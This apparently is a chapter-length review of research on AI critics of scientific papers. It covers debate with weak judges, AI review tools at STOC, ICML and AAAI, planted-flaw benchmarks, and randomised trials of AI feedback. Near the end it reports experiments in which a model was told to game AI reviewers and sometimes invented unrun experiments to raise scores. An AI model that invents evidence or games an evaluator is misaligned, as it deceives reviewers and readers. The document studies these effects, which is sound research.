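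*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared open consultancy, in which a model chooses which answer to argue for, with a debate in which one side also chooses its answer. In open consultancy, the models chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When the chosen answer was wrong, the judges, which were weaker models, were much more accurate with debate.

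They also did worse when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the researchers had assigned it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests one reason in its title. A model may argue badly for a claim it would otherwise reject, so experiments with assigned answers could make a model's sincere errors look easier to expose than they are.

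In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put people in the more realistic position of knowing that their adviser was usually but not always right. In the first of two experiments, 192 participants each answered four difficult questions about medicine, two branches of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After guessing, they could question the adviser, GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read an argument for each possible answer, also written by GPT-3.5.

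People who had read both cases got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for those who had only questioned the model. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved on their first guesses. Always accepting the model's direct answer would have given 75%, which is significantly better than the group that had only questioned the model.

Reading both cases did make people more accurate on questions that the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. It also made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer in general, which is a drawback when the model is usually right. Whether the benefit outweighs the drawback depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The tutoring paper's author might reasonably spend an hour on several false alarms to avoid publishing a conclusion that her data cannot support.

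Some of the participants' apparent skill in catching the model's mistakes was luck. They answered correctly 72 times when the model's original answer had been wrong, but in 20 of those cases the model supported the right answer when they asked it again. In 40 others, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions will work less well on models that contradict themselves less often.

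The second experiment gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, of which 75% were right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would send a non-expert in a useful direction.

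After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because a person who finds that one of the model's claims is true may wrongly take this as support for its conclusion. Online sources may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer got 73% right, which suggests that the model's answers added little for people willing to look things up, though the group was small.

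*Confirmation Bias*, the shorter version published by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), also re-examines an earlier study in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Hard questions may have led to longer conversations, but the result would also fit a simple strategy of answering when one knows the answer and trusting the model otherwise. That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. It could still suit the tutoring paper's author on questions about her own schools, but it would not help her catch a statistical error that she and the model both miss.

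None of this shows that a full debate fails when the model is usually right. The 2026 version calls the first experiment preliminary and notes that the researchers did not test multi-round debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) did compare debate with a consultancy that does not force the model to defend wrong answers. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

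### Putting a research argument up for debate

The judge in these experiments chooses between two answers written by someone else, one of which is right. An author testing her own argument has to write the question herself, and a poor question can hide a flaw in the argument. Suppose her study is about tutoring and two models debate whether tutoring raises marks. The side that says yes may be correct and deserve to win even though her study cannot show it. She would do better to ask whether her results show that the tutoring caused the eight-point gain.

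Even with the right question, the judge hears only the arguments the debaters think of. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates where human judges chose wrongly, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, despite having read the whole story and knowing which answer to defend. Two models debating the tutoring paper might argue about the sample size and the exam, and the author could judge every exchange correctly without learning that the way pupils enrolled was a problem. Debate therefore seems better suited to evaluating objections than to finding them, so an author might collect objections first and then have two models debate the most serious.

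The author is also a poor choice of judge because she is a party to the dispute and has probably believed her conclusion for months. Rahman and colleagues found that debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers from judges whose initial confidence was low, 50.0% from those with moderate confidence and only 33.3% from those with high confidence. Those judges had not written the claims and had no reputation at stake, so an author may be even harder to persuade. A colleague could read the transcript in her place, preferably without knowing which side the author is on.

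A debate can also be useful without a verdict. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes an alternative where models work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. Similarly, the tutoring paper's author could ask both debaters what evidence would settle their dispute. If they agree that it would help to see that year's marks for pupils who applied too late for a place, she can ask the schools for them.

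## AI reviewers at STOC, ICML and AAAI

A debate can help an author judge an objection only after someone has raised it. In 2025 and 2026, three computer science conferences tried using AI systems to raise objections to thousands of unpublished papers. Google offered authors private AI feedback before they submitted to STOC (theory of computing) or ICML (machine learning). AAAI, a general AI conference, added an AI review to the human reviews of every paper that reached full review. Most survey respondents liked the results, and tests with known errors show that such systems find many real flaws. It is much less clear how often they object to sound work.

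### How Google's Paper Assistant Tool reads a paper

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on Google's Gemini models, that looks for objective errors and suggests improvements but does not rate papers. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at a time, including its own reasoning, and checking one difficult proof can use up most of that limit. The simpler alternative, giving a model the whole paper once and asking what is wrong with it, can therefore leave little room to check the rest.

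Running the model many times and pooling the answers gives it more chances to find an error, but it also overwhelms the author with objections. In Jayaram and colleagues' example, each run returns 10 objections and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs produce about 100 objections, of which on average only one is both valid and critical, and the author has to check them all to find it.

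The author's position is slightly worse than that average suggests. If the runs are independent, the chance that all ten miss the error is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so more than a third of authors would work through 100 objections without finding it. The main drawback of repeated runs is the extra reading. Jayaram and colleagues write that repeated runs lower precision, but in their example one objection in 100 is valid and critical whether the author runs the model once or ten times.

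Repeated runs may find few new errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran general-purpose models on them three times. Extra runs of the same model caught no additional errors.

Google's tool instead divides the work in four steps:

1. A segmenter groups the pages by theme, such as theory or experiments. The groups can overlap, and their pages need not be adjacent.
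2. The segmenter gives each group a computing budget, with more for dense or complicated material.
3. Deep-review agents each check one group of pages, with the whole paper available as context.
4. A synthesis agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch invented papers or theorems.

The context in step 3 matters because an agent can find some flaws only by comparing two parts of a paper. The tutoring paper might explain on page 4 how pupils enrolled and on page 20 credit the tutors with the eight-point gain. Neither passage is wrong by itself, so an agent that saw only one of them would find no flaw.

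### Twenty-nine known errors

Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on papers from SPOT, a collection of manuscripts with mistakes that later led to corrections or retractions. They selected the mathematics and computer science papers with faulty equations or proofs, a total of 29 errors in 26 papers. A language model judged whether each report identified the known error, and one of the researchers checked every judgement.

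A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%), while the tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In a paper on dual Banach spaces, a topic in functional analysis, the single call accepted a false claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

The improvement is probably real despite the small sample. The tool missed only three errors, and even if the single call had caught all three, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02). The tool's detection rate is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 96%. The errors were public before the test. The model may have learned about some of them in training, and the tool's synthesis agent could search the web.

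The test did not measure false alarms. Every paper contained a known error, and the researchers counted only whether the tool's report included it. They don't report how many other objections the tool raised, or how often it finds a "fatal" error in a sound proof. Without the second figure, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio, so an author whose proof the tool rejects can't tell how worried to be.

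Jayaram and colleagues argue that a single model call on every submission to the preprint server arXiv would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers. But arXiv would also have had to check all the sound papers, and how often the model would wrongly report a fatal error in them is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that it does so for 10% of sound papers. If 10 papers in 1,000 had a fatal error and the model caught 9 of them, it would raise 108 alarms, 99 of them false.

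*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) did measure the precision of a different checker. The checker used one call to GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers and a second to filter out false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of its objections and confirmed 263 (83.2%). In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

That precision is high, but most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers judged only 86 of them, or 27% of all the objections, serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader. The share is probably lower in ordinary papers, because the sample included only papers in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake. The checker also reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers, so an author learns almost nothing from the mere fact that it objected, as with a critic told to be hostile.

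Mathematical objections, Google's speciality, may be especially unreliable. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran other AI reviewers on unaltered papers, automated checks judged 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. A system can have a low overall rate of false alarms and still be wrong about many of the equations it disputes.

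### What authors reported at STOC and ICML

The tool reviewed each of more than 4,700 submissions to the two conferences once. Both versions ran on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one in the SPOT test, so the 89.7% does not apply to the tool these authors used. The STOC version checked only mathematics, while the ICML version also examined experiments. The table gives the survey results that Jayaram and colleagues report.

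| Authors' responses | STOC (124 people) | ICML (733 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Paper became clearer or more readable | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Tool found a significant gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | – | 31% |

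The gaps in theory are the most impressive result, because referees rarely check every proof in a STOC submission. One author described a bug that "evaded us for months" and took seven or eight pages of new material to fix. But an error can take over an hour to fix without being serious. Another author said an easily fixable mistake still took two hours to write up.

Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML authors reported more gaps because machine-learning papers are less rigorous about mathematics. The difference could also come from the change in the tool or from the authors' expertise. Nobody independently checked the reported gaps, and authors who seldom write proofs may have accepted more false alarms.

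The respondents were much more likely to call the feedback helpful than to call it mostly grounded. At STOC, if the same people answered both questions, at least 37% found the feedback very or mostly helpful without finding it mostly or all grounded. That can be reasonable, since finding one fatal bug can be worth reading several false objections. In *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) write that the STOC authors, as experts, could readily tell useful points from hallucinations. An education researcher who asks the tool about a statistical method she barely knows would lack that expertise. Among the common complaints, the only one Google says it has yet to fix is that the tool falsely claims a proof or argument is wrong.

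The published figures differ. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, report that 73.3% of 869 respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, rather than the 90.7% of 733 reported elsewhere. Leaving out some respondents can't explain the difference, because the smaller sample would have to contain more satisfied people (665) than the larger one (637). Perhaps the researchers counted a milder answer as "mostly helpful" in only one source.

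According to the retrospective, the 35.4% covers only authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% only authors whose papers had experiments. For STOC, the share who found the feedback helpful is 97% in Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 94% in NeurIPS (2026) and 92.7% in the later paper. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff counted only people who agreed to have their feedback published, which may explain their higher figure.

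Self-selection is a larger problem than these discrepancies. Authors chose whether to use the tool and then whether to answer the survey. The 869 ICML responses cover at most about one in five of the roughly 4,500 papers the tool reviewed there. If theory authors responded at the same rate as everyone else, and no non-respondent had found a significant gap, the share who found one would be about 7% instead of 35%. The true share is probably between the two. The survey also had no comparison group of authors without the tool, so randomised trials are a better guide to whether such feedback leads people to revise.

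People are less enthusiastic when they judge objections one at a time. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports on a public website where anyone could upload a paper to OpenAIReview, an open-source AI reviewer. Users voted on only 690 of its 27,587 comments, liking 407 and disliking 283. A language model classed 38.5% of the disliked comments as false alarms, 17.3% as trivial, 15.2% as unreasonable requests for detail, and 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed.

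Conferences have not waited for better evidence. NeurIPS and ICLR, two other large machine-learning conferences, have since offered Google's tool to their own authors.

### One AI review for every AAAI paper

AAAI went further and made AI reviews part of its formal review process, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Each of the 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. The system used GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable available model at the time. It produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated the computing.

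ReviewerToo had given one model a range of personas. The AAAI system instead had the model examine each paper in five stages, one for each thing a referee should check:

- **Story:** whether the paper identifies a real gap in earlier work and whether its evidence supports its main claim.
- **Presentation:** whether a researcher in the field could follow it.
- **Evaluations:** whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate. The model could run code to check.
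- **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms and tables are right, again with code available.
- **Significance:** how the work compares with published research, which the model could search for online.

Each stage had access to the results of the earlier ones. The model then drafted a review, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims and mistakes, and revised it. The tutoring paper's flaw should come up under "story".

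The system rarely invented references, a well-known problem with earlier models. Biswas and colleagues checked the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews and found one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

Authors and programme committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review they saw, human or AI. They rated their agreement with each statement on a scale from −2 to 2, and the researchers received 5,834 responses. The table shows the differences in average ratings between AI and human reviews, where a plus sign means the AI reviews did better.

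| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggested useful improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggested useful improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made suggestions that were wrong or unhelpful | −0.11 |
| Made technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
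| Overemphasised minor issues | −0.38 |

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Several features of the survey favoured the AI reviews. Respondents knew which reviews came from a model, and people interested in AI reviewing may have been more likely to respond. Human reviewers also rated the papers and could get them rejected, while the AI reviews contained no verdict. Authors whose papers had just been rejected may well have judged the AI reviews more kindly for that reason. The preference for AI reviews was indeed stronger among authors than among committee members.

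The mix of respondents could also have exaggerated the differences. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and the overall averages combine authors with committee members. If authors rate reviews of their own work more harshly than committee members do, human reviews would get a lower overall average even if they were as good as the AI reviews.

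Comparisons outside AAAI give mixed support to the preference for AI reviews found there. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also describe two earlier comparisons. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. The blind ratings suggest that the preference at AAAI did not arise only because people knew which reviews came from AI.

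Commenters on the AAAI pilot most often complained that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and importance. They also complained that the reviews focused too much on minor issues. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found a similar pattern in reviews of 70 machine-learning papers. Humans wrote 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as its novelty. Three AI systems together wrote 68% of the comments about experiments and 65% of those about formal mathematics.

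### Planted flaws

Biswas and colleagues tested what the system could detect by having a model insert 783 flaws into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy. The benchmark is called SPECS, after the initials of the five stages. They compared the full system with a single prompt that asked for a review.

Two people also checked whether 35 of the flaws were real errors that a reviewer should mention. The last column shows how many they both accepted.

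| Type of flaw | Single prompt | Full system | Inspected flaws that both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The full system did better on every type, with the largest gain on story. That is encouraging for the tutoring paper's author, whose draft has a story flaw. But the inspectors agreed that nine of the 35 flaws were too minor to mention, and disagreed about four more. The benchmark therefore penalises a sensible referee for ignoring minor issues and rewards a system that overemphasises them. Biswas and colleagues also didn't test the system on unaltered copies, so their benchmark, like Google's, measures recall but not false alarms.

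The best systems perform roughly as well in other planted-flaw tests. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields, and GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 in Litvak's psychology papers. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the best rates were 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the errors the researchers designed to be subtle. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

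In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, long, detailed instructions improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's checking of numbers and mathematics the most. In astrophysics, it caught 45.2% of mathematical errors with these instructions, up from 2.4% with a one-sentence request.

Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, found 28.8% of all the errors in the astrophysics papers when given the one-sentence request and 61.0% when given the detailed instructions. In the first case it only read the papers and replied, while in the second it also wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the calculations.

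Combining different models helps more than repeating one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, six models together found 83.3% of the errors, 11.7 percentage points more than the best one alone. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. But a paper's author would have to read many comments to benefit. The version of GPT-5.5 that caught 71 errors made about 51 comments per paper, and the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking together made about 364, including duplicates. Nobody checked how many of the comments were valid.

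All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion. None of the systems' reviews mentioned that the researchers might have left something out, though a careful referee would. The tutoring paper could have the same problem. If its author never mentioned that pupils chose whether to join, a critic would have to notice that the paper didn't explain how they enrolled.

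### Broken reasoning and harmless edits

A reviewer with a high detection rate might also report flaws where there are none. In a 2025 experiment, Dycke and Gurevych compared how automatic reviews responded to broken reasoning and to harmless edits, and found no stronger response to the broken reasoning.

They began by having a language model map each paper's reasoning, from results to conclusions to findings. The model then broke a link at one of three levels:

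- **Findings.** It changed the claim so that the conclusions no longer supported it, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a condition.
- **Conclusions.** It added something the experiments had not shown. One paper reported a 5% increase in accuracy, and the altered copy also claimed "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- **Results.** It weakened or reversed a result but left the conclusion that depended on it.

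The 133 papers yielded 391 broken copies and 540 with harmless changes. Each automatic reviewer reviewed the original and all its copies, and the researchers measured how far the reviews of the copies departed from the review of the original. For each feature of the reviews, such as the overall score, they then calculated

z = |average change after broken reasoning − average change after harmless edits| / standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits.

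A reviewer that reacts only to real flaws would have a high z. Averaged over the three measured features, the best real system had a z of 0.126. The rigged control reviewer had a z of 1.702.

The reviewers in the experiment may have noticed some of the flaws, since a reviewer could have named one in a single sentence without measurably changing the review's overall tone or score. Some of the planted flaws were also not clear-cut. Human annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed only weakly about which ones did.

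In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) ran a more direct test on 115 papers from the same collection by checking whether the review listed the planted error among the paper's weaknesses. Their system, a small model trained to keep a running log of claims and unanswered questions, listed 27% of the errors. The best of the earlier systems they tested listed 21%, although it ran on a model about 50 times as large. All the models were open ones, which are weaker than the leading commercial models.

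Leading models can clearly detect faulty reasoning, so the claim that automatic reviewers fail to do so is out of date. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview found 70.0% of planted reasoning errors, such as circular arguments and missing cases in proofs, and 85.2% of flaws in experiments, including reversed causes and misread results. GPT-5 had already found two-thirds of the story flaws at AAAI.

An AI reviewer can also find a flaw and then leave it out of its review. Fang and colleagues found that their system had logged some errors without mentioning them in the review. At AAAI, the significance stage found 53.2% of the flaws of its own type, but only 44.8% appeared in the final reviews. An author using a critic that works in stages should therefore read its notes as well as its report.

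None of these later studies repeated the comparison with harmless edits, so it remains unknown whether the newer systems would pass Dycke and Gurevych's test. The closest evidence is the number of comments OpenAIReview made on stronger and weaker papers. With GPT-5.5, it averaged 22 comments on machine-learning papers with poor reviews, rejections or no later publication, and 16 on papers with many citations, awards or high scores. The weaker paper received more comments in 83% of the pairs compared. The system can evidently tell better papers from worse ones, but a paper that receives 16 comments may still be excellent.

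## Randomised trials of AI feedback on papers and reviews

Most authors who answered Google's surveys at STOC and ICML said AI feedback had helped them, but they would probably have made some of the same changes without it. Two large trials avoided this problem by randomly choosing which papers or reviews got AI feedback. In both, the feedback led people to revise more. Whether the revisions were improvements is much less certain, and experiments on repeated revision suggest that a draft can get a higher score from an AI reviewer without getting any better.

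### Emails to the authors of 31,020 preprints

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a trial on papers first posted to arXiv between January and June 2024. They randomly assigned papers within each of 150 fields to a treatment or control group. Authors in the treatment group received an email with a private link to AI feedback on their paper, while authors in the control group received nothing. The feedback included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check.

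The researchers generated the feedback in 2024 from the first version of each paper and sent it one to five months after the paper appeared. By then, 3,320 of the original 34,340 papers had a new version, so the researchers excluded them, leaving 15,542 papers with feedback and 15,478 without. This should not bias the comparison, because the same rule applied to both groups and depended only on revisions posted before any emails went out.

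Over the next month, authors posted an average of 0.044 new versions per paper in the treatment group and 0.039 in the control group. The relative increase was 12.55% (p < 0.05), but the absolute increase was only 0.005, or one extra revision for every 200 papers and about 75 across the treatment group. A rough calculation that treats revisions as rare, independent events gives a 95% confidence interval for the absolute increase from almost zero to about 0.009, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

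This is an intent-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone assigned to get the email, whether or not they opened it, with everyone assigned to get nothing. Comparing only the authors who read the feedback with the control group would be misleading, because conscientious authors may be more likely both to open the link and to revise. But including people who ignored the email dilutes the result. If a fifth of the authors read the feedback and the email had no effect on the others, the effect among readers would be five times as large, or one extra revision for every 40 papers.

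However, the email itself may have had an effect, since a message about a paper posted months earlier could remind its authors of corrections they had been meaning to make. The control group got no such reminder. Wang and colleagues argue that an email without feedback would have been a poor comparison because people might have dismissed it as spam. An email with a general checklist, like the written steps that Han and Martelaro gave design students, would have been more credible and would have shown whether feedback on the author's own paper does more than general advice.

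The researchers also point out that authors in the treatment group later used language models slightly more. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI, detection software attributed 15.0% of the text in the treatment group's later abstracts to language models, compared with 14.2% in the control group's. This may mean that authors engaged with the feedback, but an email merely reminding them that such tools exist could have had the same effect.

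The increase in revisions appeared mainly among less established authors and papers with fewer references. The table gives the relative increase for each of these groups, and the p-values for the effect among more established authors and papers with more references.

| Group | Increase in revisions | p-value in the opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| No contacted author based in a country where English is an official language | 19.9% | 0.98 |
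| Papers with fewer references | 26.4% | 0.63 |
| Authors with a lower h-index (a measure of how often others cite their papers) | 20.2% | 0.31 |
| Authors at an earlier career stage | 18.9% | 0.28 |

An effect that is significant in one group but not in the other does not by itself show that the groups differ. If the differences are real, Wang and colleagues may be right that AI feedback is most useful to people who have few colleagues to criticise their drafts. But less established authors might have had more mistakes to correct, or been more willing to follow bad advice. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because nobody assessed whether the papers improved.

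When the researchers classified the edits, they found that surface changes, such as corrections to language and formatting, were about equally common in both groups. Substantive changes were somewhat more common in the treatment group, but the researchers call this increase only "directional". In the discussion section, they nevertheless say that the feedback prompted substantive revisions.

Even a reliable increase in substantive revisions would not show that papers improved. If the tutoring paper had been in the trial, a new version with a catchier title and a new version that withdrew the claim that tutoring caused the gain would each have counted as one revision. No revision would have been counted if the author had realised that her comparison was unsound and put the paper aside to collect better data.

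The estimated size of the effect may also be out of date. Today's models find many more errors than 2024 models did, which could make their feedback more persuasive. But authors can now easily get such feedback before they post a paper, so an unsolicited email might add less.

### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR

The ICLR trial gave feedback to reviewers instead of authors. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 that looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system suggested ways to improve existing comments but was not designed to raise new objections. Reviewers received the suggestions privately an hour after submitting a review, and could ignore them or revise the review.

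One reviewer, for example, asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open language models. After receiving AI feedback that the paper appeared to include Llama 2 results, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the other selected reviews were already good enough to need none. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect because it leaves out the selected reviews that received no feedback. Even if reviewers had revised none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would have been 22.4%, about 13 percentage points above the control group.

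This effect is far larger than the one in the arXiv trial, probably because the reviewers had just been working on the text and could improve a comment in a few minutes. Even so, they adopted only an estimated 17.7% of all the suggestions, based on a language model's comparison of the reviews before and after revision.

Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which had been revised, and preferred the revised version in 89% of 100 cases. The ICLR organisers' summary, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* by Zou and Thakkar, reports that quality improved in 89% of cases, but the sample included only reviews by reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. If the 89% applied to every revised review, fewer than a quarter of the reviews that received feedback would have improved.

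The quality comparison also left out the control group, whose reviewers revised more than 2,000 reviews on their own. The judges might have preferred many of those revisions too. The comparison was meant to test whether reviews had become clearer, more specific and easier to act on, so the judges could have preferred a revision that only explained a mistaken objection more clearly.

The fully randomised results are more modest. Selection for feedback lengthened reviews by 14 words on average and authors' replies by 6%. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign of greater engagement, but more detailed criticism may take more words to answer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, but the difference was not significant.

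### Polishing a review without rethinking it

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. Of those surveyed, 78.4% had considered revising their reviews and 56.9% had done so, about twice the revision rate in the trial. The survey therefore probably attracted unusually engaged reviewers. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (correlation −0.30), which resembles the pattern among arXiv authors.

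Of the 19 people who described their revisions, nine added explanations or examples and six made their wording clearer. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". An interviewee said a 200-word review might have grown to 250 words, but did not find the feedback very useful. Chen and colleagues conclude that reviewers used the feedback to polish their reviews rather than fundamentally change them.

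This is partly because the system commented on how reviewers expressed their objections and left the judgements to them. Timing may also matter, since one reviewer complained that the AI acted "like a critic" after the review was finished. Similarly, an author who consults a simulated critic the night before a deadline may prefer to change a few sentences rather than reconsider her comparison.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of revisions directly in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*. The trial included 354 undergraduates, who wrote 1,366 essays. Some received feedback from teaching assistants alone, and others from teaching assistants who could adopt or edit an AI's suggestions. The second group's revisions were better by 0.50 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. This is stronger evidence of improvement than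 either of the larger trials provides. But teaching assistants screened the suggestions, and a student essay is easier to assess than new research, so the result doesn't show how well authors would do if they had to separate good objections from bad ones themselves.

### Ten rounds with the same AI reviewer

An author may be tempted to keep revising a paper and asking a chatbot for new reviews until they are favourable. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested one round of this process without a human author. A model rewrote 60 ICLR papers in response to AI reviews, and the papers' AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. The researchers attribute the increase to changes in style. The rewritten papers also became more similar to one another.

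Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, point out that the instructions for those rewrites did not rule out substantive changes. They tried stricter instructions and more rounds on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language technology. In each round, the open model Qwen-3.6 reviewed a paper and scored it from 1 to 5 overall, and a model then edited the paper to answer one of the criticisms. The table compares scores before the first round and after the tenth.

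| Instructions for editing | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only new reviews | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Seek a top score through cosmetic edits | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Make minor edits to "game" the review | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Make any change, including inventing evidence | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose with no editing. The average gain was only 0.20 standard deviations, and it was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected (0.32) than for accepted ones (0.13). The second and third sets of instructions both prohibited new experiments and changes of meaning, so the difference between their results is probably due to wording or chance rather than to how much freedom the editor had.

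Allowing the model to invent evidence did not help papers more than cosmetic editing did. When allowed to, the model mostly described experiments that nobody had run. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that safety training kept the model from inventing more. The result is only mildly reassuring, because scores still rose as often for papers with invented experiments as for papers with honest cosmetic edits.

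The scores were also unstable. When Qwen-3.6 reviewed the same unaltered paper three times, at least one score differed for 51% to 85% of papers, depending on the prompt. An author who asks for a new score after every edit and stops when it goes up may therefore credit her last edit with a chance increase.

*AiraXiv* illustrates the risk of relying on the critic's own score. The open-access platform gives authors AI reviews and lets them submit new versions. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports that resubmitted papers generally had higher median AI scores and presents this as evidence that authors used the feedback to refine their work. They may well have, but the rescored papers in *Review Arcade* show why such a claim needs a comparison with unchanged papers.

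### Why a higher score may not mean a better paper

A higher AI score would be more informative if AI scores closely matched human judgements. The best model that Hatzel and colleagues tested missed the average human score by about 0.70 points, whereas giving every paper 2.5 would have missed by 0.64. In the 60 ICLR papers, the correlation between AI and human scores was 0.15, although human reviewers of the same paper agreed no better with one another (0.14). In a larger set of 8,015 papers, human scores matched acceptance decisions more closely than AI scores did. When one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the average human score ranks the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, compared with 71% for reviews that detection software classified as written by AI.

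AI scores also depend strongly on presentation. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 when a paper's presentation changed but its scientific evidence did not.

But better presentation can improve a paper. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that when a score changes while the scientific content stays fixed, we cannot tell from the change alone whether it reflects clearer writing or manipulation. Human reviewers did not assess the edited papers in *Review Arcade*, so some of them may have deserved their higher scores.

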